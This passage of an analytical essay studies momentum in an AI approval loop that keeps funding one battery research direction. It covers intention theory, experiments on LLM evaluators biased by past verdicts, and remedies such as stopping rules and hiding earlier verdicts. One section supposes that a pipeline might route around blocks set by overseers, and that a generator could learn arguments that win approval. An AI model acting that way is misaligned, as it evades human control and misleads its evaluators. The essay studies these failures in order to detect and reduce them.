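When a direction survives for years, through changes of staff and models, the loop can appear to be trying to maintain it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention gives a way to check whether it is. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. His later paper *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) explains that such plans raise the problem of finding means, filter the possible solutions and guide action, and that rational plans have some stability over time.

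An intention makes a person less likely to reconsider, leads them to look for ways to carry it out, and screens out incompatible options. Someone who intends to see a Broadway musical next month doesn't reopen the question every morning. They look up trains and hotels, and they don't seriously consider an invitation to be in another city that evening.

The evaluator alone hardly fits this description, even if it is strongly biased, partly because it reconsiders A every quarter. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which means reopening the question, from revising it, which means changing the answer. An intention saves effort by keeping the question closed, whereas momentum in an approval loop biases the answer each time the question is reopened.

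Researchers have built agents that do keep the question closed. In Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes, Pollack and Ringuette had an agent consider a new hole only if:

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

The threshold v keeps the Tileworld agent from dropping its current goal for small temptations. B faces a similar hurdle at the battery laboratory, since it must be $2 million better than A to have an even chance, and $2.2 million better a quarter later. But the Tileworld agent uses v to save the time a full comparison would take, while the battery evaluator has already made the full comparison when the $20 million affects its judgment, so its hurdle saves no effort. Cariani recounts that Kinny and Georgeff tested agents in a variant of Tileworld and found that those that never reconsidered did best when the world changed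 slowly, while those that reconsidered constantly did best when it changed very fast. The battery evaluator's hurdle rises for reasons unrelated to how fast battery research is changing.

The evaluator doesn't search for means either. It reads a proposal and approves or rejects it, and if no proposal would advance A, it can't come up with one.

The evaluator also doesn't screen out B, because it reads and weighs B's plan, however unfairly. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) offers a further test. It argues that a person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs in a way that desires need not be. A person can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. If the evaluator reviewed A and B in separate sessions and approved both, although the files show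 that each needs the furnace full time, its approvals would resemble desires more than intentions. If it approves only one plan each quarter because the rules allow only one, the consistency comes from the rules.

The whole pipeline comes closer to having a goal. Its files carry A from one quarter to the next, even if every person and model is replaced. The generator reads those files and works out the next steps for A, which is a search for means. If all twelve plans it writes are for A, B is screened out before it reaches the evaluator.

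But a generator may omit B without filtering options the way an intention does. Bratman's filter removes only the options that conflict with the plan. If A and B both need the furnace, B conflicts with A, but fixing the laboratory's ventilation doesn't. If the generator stops proposing B but still suggests the ventilation work when it would help, it is screening options by whether they conflict with A. If it stops proposing both, its prompt has probably just filled up with text about A.

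Some models also repeat a choice when nobody has invested in it. Molinaro and colleagues let people and language models choose which of six potions to try to brew in each of 144 rounds. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions. Most of the models either kept making one potion whose recipe they had found or performed poorly, and separate runs of the same model behaved much alike. A generator that repeats its choices this way could keep proposing A every quarter without any commitment to it.

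A well-designed filter also makes an exception for outstanding alternatives. For example, a person who plans to go to New York may reconsider when a favourite artist announces a concert at home. Cariani proposes that an artificial agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with little or no effort. A generator that writes only about A makes no such exception, even if B becomes ten times better. The pipeline can therefore be more rigid than an agent that sensibly intends to pursue A.

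### When direction A is blocked

Blocking A is a better test of whether the loop has A as a goal, because a system that only tends to repeat itself and a system that pursues an end should then behave differently. Suppose that A depends on a lithium salt from a single supplier, who stops selling it, and that B doesn't need the salt. The loop might respond in several ways:

- It keeps approving much the same plan for A, which the technicians can no longer carry out. This is inertia.
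- It switches to B. It is then pursuing the laboratory's goal of a better battery, and A was only a means to it.
- The generator proposes making the salt in-house, at a price that leaves A far worse than B, and the evaluator approves. This looks like pursuit of A for its own sake.

A single run wouldn't settle the matter, because the loop could also choose to make the salt through a reasonable mistake about A's prospects. The laboratory would need to compare many runs with runs of a second loop that had the same equipment, data and blocked supply but had never approved or paid for A. If both loops chose to make the salt equally often, the first loop's history wouldn't explain its choice.

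Even a difference between them could have an ordinary explanation, because the files probably contain earlier plans for obtaining materials, and a language model could adapt one without any tendency to protect A. The alternative route should therefore resemble anything on file as little as possible. For example, a partner institute could offer to bring A's chemistry to market under another name, using its own equipment and staff. A system whose goal was A's success should favour this offer. An evaluator merely swayed by the $20 million would have no extra reason to approve it, because nothing in its files links that money to the new name.

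The laboratory could also change the goal in the prompt. Drexler points out that a goal-driven agent may resist changes to its goals, whereas a generative planning model takes its goal from each new prompt. Suppose the laboratory asked for a battery that A's chemistry could not produce. If the loop dropped A at once, its earlier persistence wouldn't amount to a lasting goal. If it kept proposing A with increasingly strained arguments, either inertia or a goal could be responsible, and blocking A again would help tell them apart.

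The experiments on AI evaluators discussed so far didn't test these predictions about what each kind of loop would do. Most examined single verdicts, and the agents in the dead-end searches never faced a blocked route they might try to get around.

### Inertia or an agent

There is a serious case for calling the whole pipeline an agent. Its separate parts should not rule this out, because the best-known artificial agent based on Bratman's theory has them too. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketched a design in which one module works out means to ends, another filters the options, and a third weighs those that remain. The agent's intentions are a data structure that these modules share. The battery pipeline has rough equivalents. Its files hold the plan, its generator finds means and narrows the options, and its evaluator weighs them.

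It also doesn't matter much that no component has anything like a human intention. Cariani argues that for somebody building an artificial agent, it matters little or not at all whether intentions are separate mental states or combinations of beliefs and desires, because what counts is their role in the design. By that standard, if the pipeline kept A going as circumstances changed, found new means when old ones failed and excluded whatever conflicted with A, it would, for practical purposes, have the goal of continuing A. Drexler's separation of roles wouldn't prevent this by itself.

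The argument against is that the pipeline may be an agent of some kind, but A is not its goal. Its goal is the better battery that the laboratory asked for, and momentum makes it worse at pursuing that. Someone who habitually takes a slow road to work is trying to get to work and has no second goal of driving on that road. If the road were closed, habit would still lead them straight to the closure, whereas a goal of using the road would lead them to look for another way onto it.

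The laboratory may not have a goal of making A succeed, even though all of its work aims at that. Bratman argues that people can aim at something without intending it. In his example, a skilled player tries to hit a target in each of two video games at once, knowing that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is reasonable because it improves the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would be irrational because the player knows it is impossible. So the player must be aiming at the targets without intending to hit each of them. Similarly, the technicians can do everything possible this quarter to make A work while the laboratory remains ready to drop it.

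The case against calling this momentum a goal seems stronger for the kind of pipeline considered so far. The evaluator's bias follows the record of past spending and approvals, so we have no reason to expect it to extend to a new route without that record. The generator does look for means, but it was asked to find means to a better battery. Inertia explains the loop's persistence with fewer assumptions until we observe a blocked loop finding a costly new way to continue A, and doing so more often because of A's history.

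The distinction matters to whoever has to stop A. If the loop is inert, cutting off the salt or money stops the work, though the loop may waste a quarter on plans that nobody can carry out. If the loop pursues A, people also have to watch for new routes around whatever they block. Training the generator on past verdicts is probably the most likely way for an inert loop to start pursuing A. The generator could learn which arguments get plans for A approved, then use them to support a new route after someone closes the old one.

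## What reduces momentum and what that costs

Cutting off direction A's money would stop it, but would also throw away whatever A could still achieve. The battery laboratory would rather fund whichever direction has the better next plan. Researchers have tested several ways to get people to decide like that, and a few ways to get AI models to. The results are mixed, and most of the remedies also make it easier to drop a good direction by mistake.

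### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies, before any results are known, which result will end a project, so the person writing it has no failure to explain away yet. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies for escalation. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets and change the policy if the project missed them.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives leaned strongly towards keeping it. The study tested five decision aids. Better information and rules that the executives wrote for themselves at the launch did little to reduce this commitment. A rule set for them in advance worked much better, but no aid reduced commitment to the level of the control condition.

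The two studies seem to disagree about how much a target helps on its own. Perhaps executives who choose their own target set it too low, or feel free to reinterpret it later. An approval loop can prevent such reinterpretation by having ordinary software enforce the target, so that A's next plan never reaches the evaluator after a miss.

A strict stopping rule can end sound directions, because they sometimes miss their targets too. Suppose a sound direction meets its target in 80% of quarters and an unsound one in 30%. If one miss ends the work, a sound direction has only an 11% chance of lasting ten quarters. If it takes two misses in a row, that chance rises to 73%, but an unsound direction lasts about 3.5 quarters on average instead of 1.4. At $2 million a quarter, waiting for the second miss costs about $4 million more for each unsound direction.

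The rule should also depend on results, because a cap on total spending could stop A when one more payment would bring a $24 million return, as in the example based on Heath's mental budgets.

A bigger weakness is that a stopping rule tests only A's results, and A could meet every target for years even though B would have done better.

### A different decision-maker

In the experiments by Boulding and colleagues, having a new person decide whether to stop worked slightly better than the predetermined rule. Kenneth Dunegan tested the same idea in a working organization and found support for it under some conditions. These findings agree with the evidence from banks that replaced their managers, and with the mixed results of replicating Staw's work on changing who is responsible.

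A newcomer has to learn what the old evaluator knew, and some of that won't be in the files. Newcomers also disagree with one another, so frequent replacement can make the laboratory's choices more erratic. Handing over to a fresh run of the same AI model takes no effort, but it probably changes less than bringing in a new person does. A different company's model might help more, if it doesn't share the old one's preferences.

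### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

A manager whose bonus depends on A's success has a reason to continue A, because stopping makes the failure final. If the company instead judges how carefully the manager decided, the manager can succeed by stopping A. Simonson and Staw found that making people answer for their decision process reduced escalation, while making them answer for the outcome tended to increase it.

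This remedy has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in its replication atlas, lists one replication of the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original procedure closely and didn't reproduce the effects, so they ran a second with stronger accountability. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, also dispute the general view that judging people on their process is always better.

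In an approval loop, an evaluator who is scored on written reasons, whether a person or a model, can get better at writing reasons for A. The laboratory would still need to check whether its approved plans tend to succeed, because reasoning that looks careful but keeps leading to bad choices isn't good reasoning. It could learn little about this from one quarter's result, but might learn a lot from forty.

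Simonson and Staw's other successful remedy was to make bad outcomes less threatening. Dunegan tested the related advice of lowering the risk that the project fails and found that it didn't reduce escalation. The researchers told o4-mini that its job was at stake, but an AI evaluator faces no such threat unless somebody writes one into its prompt, and leaving it out has no downside.

### Advice from an AI model

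Human evaluators could also ask a language model whether they are making a mistake. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment on this by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organization that began inside the British government. BIT gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions to make. One group had no help, and another could open a chatbot if they wanted. A third saw the chatbot's advice by default, and a fourth got a chatbot that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving them answers.

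In the sunk cost question, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and the local library then offered a better room for free. In the scenario, some had already paid the hotel the full $300, while others had paid a $30 deposit and would owe $270 on the day. Without help, people were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had paid in full. The gap was 16 points among those who saw the chatbot's advice by default. The other two versions of the chatbot made no significant difference.

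The 29-point difference is not purely a sunk cost effect. People who had paid only the deposit would have had to spend another $270 to keep the hotel, which gave them a good reason to switch that the others didn't have. Still, the free library room was the better choice in both versions, and the chatbot said so in both.

The groups also differed in who finished the survey. The chatbot took time to answer, and only 70% of the people who saw its advice by default finished, compared with 94% of those without it. Those who stayed may have been more patient to begin with.

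BIT then took the chatbot away and asked everyone about a cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews. The size of the sunk cost effect didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people would have to consult an adviser of this kind every quarter. Its advice would also have to be right. On another question, about magazine subscriptions, seeing the advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that a seller adds to make an expensive one look attractive.

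The experiment also gives some support to judging decisions by their reasoning. People imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. Without advice, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the passenger missed the flight than if the trip had gone well. The advice cut this difference to 10 points. An evaluator who reacted to results in the same way would drop a good battery plan after one unlucky quarter.

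### Instructions to an AI evaluator

The cheapest thing to try with an AI evaluator is a sentence in its prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two. One told the judge to work through the scoring criteria step by step, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They tested both on GPT-4.1 with a single summary, comparing its average score when it saw no record with its score when it saw an earlier failing one:

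| Instruction | No record | With a failing score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and working step by step made it larger. The warning raised the judge's scores both with and without the record. Because it lifted the summary over the pass mark of 4 when the record was included, somebody who looked only at those scores would think the warning had worked. A developer who tests such a warning also needs scores given without the record.

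The warning did better on Infobip's messaging campaigns. When GPT-4.1 saw a false label on campaigns that the older classifier had got right, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the false label. Step-by-step reasoning showed no clear benefit for these campaigns, and accuracy with it was only 68% even without a false label. Both instructions helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's real mistakes, but it still corrected fewer when it could see the old label.

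Reasoning before answering had a mixed effect on the refund requests too. When Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek reason first, changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve moved its approval rate by 38 percentage points instead of 55. But reasoning also made it much stricter. Without any past cases, it approved 25% of the requests, compared with 54% when it answered directly.

A warning is worth adding (it made each call about 6% longer), but the laboratory shouldn't rely on one it hasn't tested on its own evaluator.

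### Hiding old verdicts or deciding them again

Removing the record of earlier verdicts is more direct, because an evaluator can't follow a verdict it never sees. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out details of earlier evaluations that are irrelevant to the current one. Hiding the $20 million as well would probably matter more for a human evaluator than for an AI one.

Yao and colleagues tested an alternative that still shows DeepSeek past cases. Before DeepSeek saw a past case, a model decided it again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one. To test whether this stops errors from spreading, they deliberately reversed some of the stored decisions.

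When a quarter of the decisions were reversed at random, the wrong records shifted DeepSeek's verdicts by about 16 points on the main measure. The goal was to reduce this shift by at least 70%. The four versions of the intervention reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, but the data were also consistent with no reduction. The intervention fell short partly because the checking model made its own mistakes, which then went into the record.

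A later analysis, which counted only movement towards the reversed decisions, looks more favourable. The shift was 18 points with random errors and 40 points when the errors were concentrated in the cases DeepSeek was most likely to see. Deciding the cases again left a shift of between −2 and 10 points. Deleting the decisions left about 3 points with random errors but 17 with concentrated ones. The difference may arise because deletion also removes correct past decisions, which guide the evaluator.

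For the battery laboratory, this would mean judging all ten earlier plans again each quarter, using only what was known at the time. This takes little effort with a language model, but it only corrects wrong verdicts. Momentum could still make the eleventh approval of A too easy even if all ten earlier approvals were right.

### What else the history contains

The main objection to hiding history is that an evaluator needs much of it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the danger of removing history, although it is about agents carrying out tasks rather than evaluators approving plans.

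Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the record of the agent's work, left the grid as it was, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares it got right:

| Record that the next model saw | Squares right |
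|---|---|
| The original | 50% |
| Edited to look as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| The original with an empty note | 51% |
| The original with a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% |

Tidying the record worked worse than leaving it unedited, even though the tidied version contained the right answer. Little in the record prompted the next model to revisit a square that already looked finished.

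The tidy record was false, so this doesn't show that leaving something out is harmful. The helpful note was true, supplied the answer and indicated that work remained, so we can't tell which of these helped. Most runs used all 24 allowed steps, so some might have fixed more squares with more steps.

In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after they had changed a database, and varied both whether the change was really there and whether the agent had been told it succeeded. When the change was missing, the next model completed the task 28% of the time after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was there, the rates were 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. A false failure message can also lead an agent to repeat a change. In tasks where the agent had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of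 runs after a false report of failure, and in 4% after a true report of success.

Suppose the battery laboratory's technicians made a batch of test cells too thick in the sixth quarter, and the cells are still in the storeroom. If someone deletes the record of that mistake, the next evaluator will be wrong about what the laboratory owns. Deleting the ten approvals would not cause this error. The laboratory can therefore hide verdicts and spending totals with much less risk than it can hide mistakes, measurements or the state of its equipment.

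If an earlier evaluator inspected the furnace in person, the findings should go into the new file as facts, without the vote.

Hiding history can also make the laboratory switch back and forth. The unbiased evaluator in the illustrative model still picks A 27% of the time. If each quarter's verdict is independent of the last, the laboratory changes direction in 39% of quarters. If each change costs $1.5 million in penalties and retraining, the changes cost about $590,000 a quarter. The quarters spent on A lose another $270,000, for a total of $860,000.

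A laboratory that never switched from A would lose $1 million a quarter, so removing the bias is barely worth the cost. If each change cost more than about $1.9 million, the laboratory would be better off keeping the worse battery.

Most of that waste is avoidable. An evaluator who doesn't see the sunk costs should still see the laboratory's current direction and the cost of changing it, because these are facts about the present, not past spending. If the evaluator subtracts $1.5 million from the value of whichever plan would require a change, the laboratory changes direction in only 13% of quarters, and its total loss falls to about $360,000 a quarter.

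### A fresh alternative in every cycle

None of these remedies helps if all twelve proposals are for A. The laboratory could require at least one serious proposal for something else each quarter, or tell its models to look for reasons against the current direction.

Xiao and Yu tested instructions of this kind, though against a mistaken suggestion and not against earlier work. A user asked who had written an invented book of tables, named the wrong person, and asked the search agent to check. One instruction told the agent to look for evidence against its leading answer. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points:

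| Model | Look for contrary evidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The user's suggestion hadn't misled Sonnet 4.6, so the instructions had nothing to correct. The two GPT models had mostly stopped finding the contrary evidence after the suggestion, and with the instructions they found much of it again. MiniMax opened more of that evidence when told to look for it but still gave more wrong answers. These were exploratory tests on six models, but they show that the same instruction can help one evaluator and harm another.

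Changing the process may be safer than adding a sentence to the prompt. The laboratory could reserve two of its twelve places for plans from a separate run of the generator, which would see the goal, the budget and a list of the equipment but no reports on A. If those two plans never won, the laboratory would be choosing the best of ten plans instead of twelve. If plan values were spread evenly between zero and $3 million, that would cost about $42,000 a quarter.

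A required alternative can easily become a formality, with a weak plan for B written only to lose to A. Even a good plan for B will lack measurements, so the laboratory could spend $100,000 of each quarter's $2 million on a small trial of the best plan it rejected. This takes that money from A, but after a few quarters the evaluator would have measurements to compare with A's.

### Reviewing the eleventh plan in two stages

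The battery laboratory can combine several of these ideas in one review. As before, the next quarter of A is worth $1 million after costs and the next quarter of B $2 million. In the first stage, the evaluator gets a file with:

- both plans, in the same format and at about the same length
- the measurements so far, with known mistakes and their corrections
- the present state of the equipment and stores
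- all the costs still to come, including any cost of changing direction

The file leaves out the $20 million, the ten approvals and the 110 rejections. The evaluator can probably guess that A is the established direction, but this does little harm. The evaluator forecasts the value of each plan, chooses one and gives its reasons. The laboratory reveals the spending and the approval record only in the second stage.

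With an AI evaluator, separate runs for the two stages are better because a model that has already written down a choice may stick to it. In a hypothetical test, 400 runs get only the first file, and 120 (30%) choose A. Another 400 get the same file plus the real record, and 192 (48%) choose A. A third group of 400 gets the first file plus an equally long record of unrelated projects, and 132 (33%) choose A.

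The 3-point difference between the first file alone and the file with unrelated records probably comes from the extra length or from chance. The relevant difference is the 15 points between the real record and the unrelated one. With this many runs, its 95% interval is about 8 to 22 points. With 100 runs in each group, the interval would be about 2 to 28 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

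Even those 15 points could reflect evidence rather than momentum. Suppose many of the runs that chose A mention an evaluator's note from the seventh quarter, which warned that B's solvent would ruin the furnace seals. If the technicians confirm this and the repair would cost $1.2 million, B is worth only $800,000 and A is the right choice. The note should have been in the first file, so the laboratory adds it and runs the test again. If 60% now choose A with the unrelated record and 61% with the real one, the note accounted for nearly all of the difference. If the figures are 60% and 74%, most of the momentum remains, and the laboratory should go by the first-stage verdicts.

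A human evaluator can't review the plan 400 times, so the forecasts matter more. If an evaluator values A at $1 million and B at $2 million in both stages but switches from B to A after seeing the record, they are almost certainly giving weight to the past. If their forecast for A rises, they should be able to point to the entry in the record that raised it. An unchanged choice is harder to interpret, because people also like to stand by what they said an hour ago.

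Preparing two files every quarter takes work. If the real record makes no difference in several reviews, the laboratory can go back to showing evaluators everything at once. It can then repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt.
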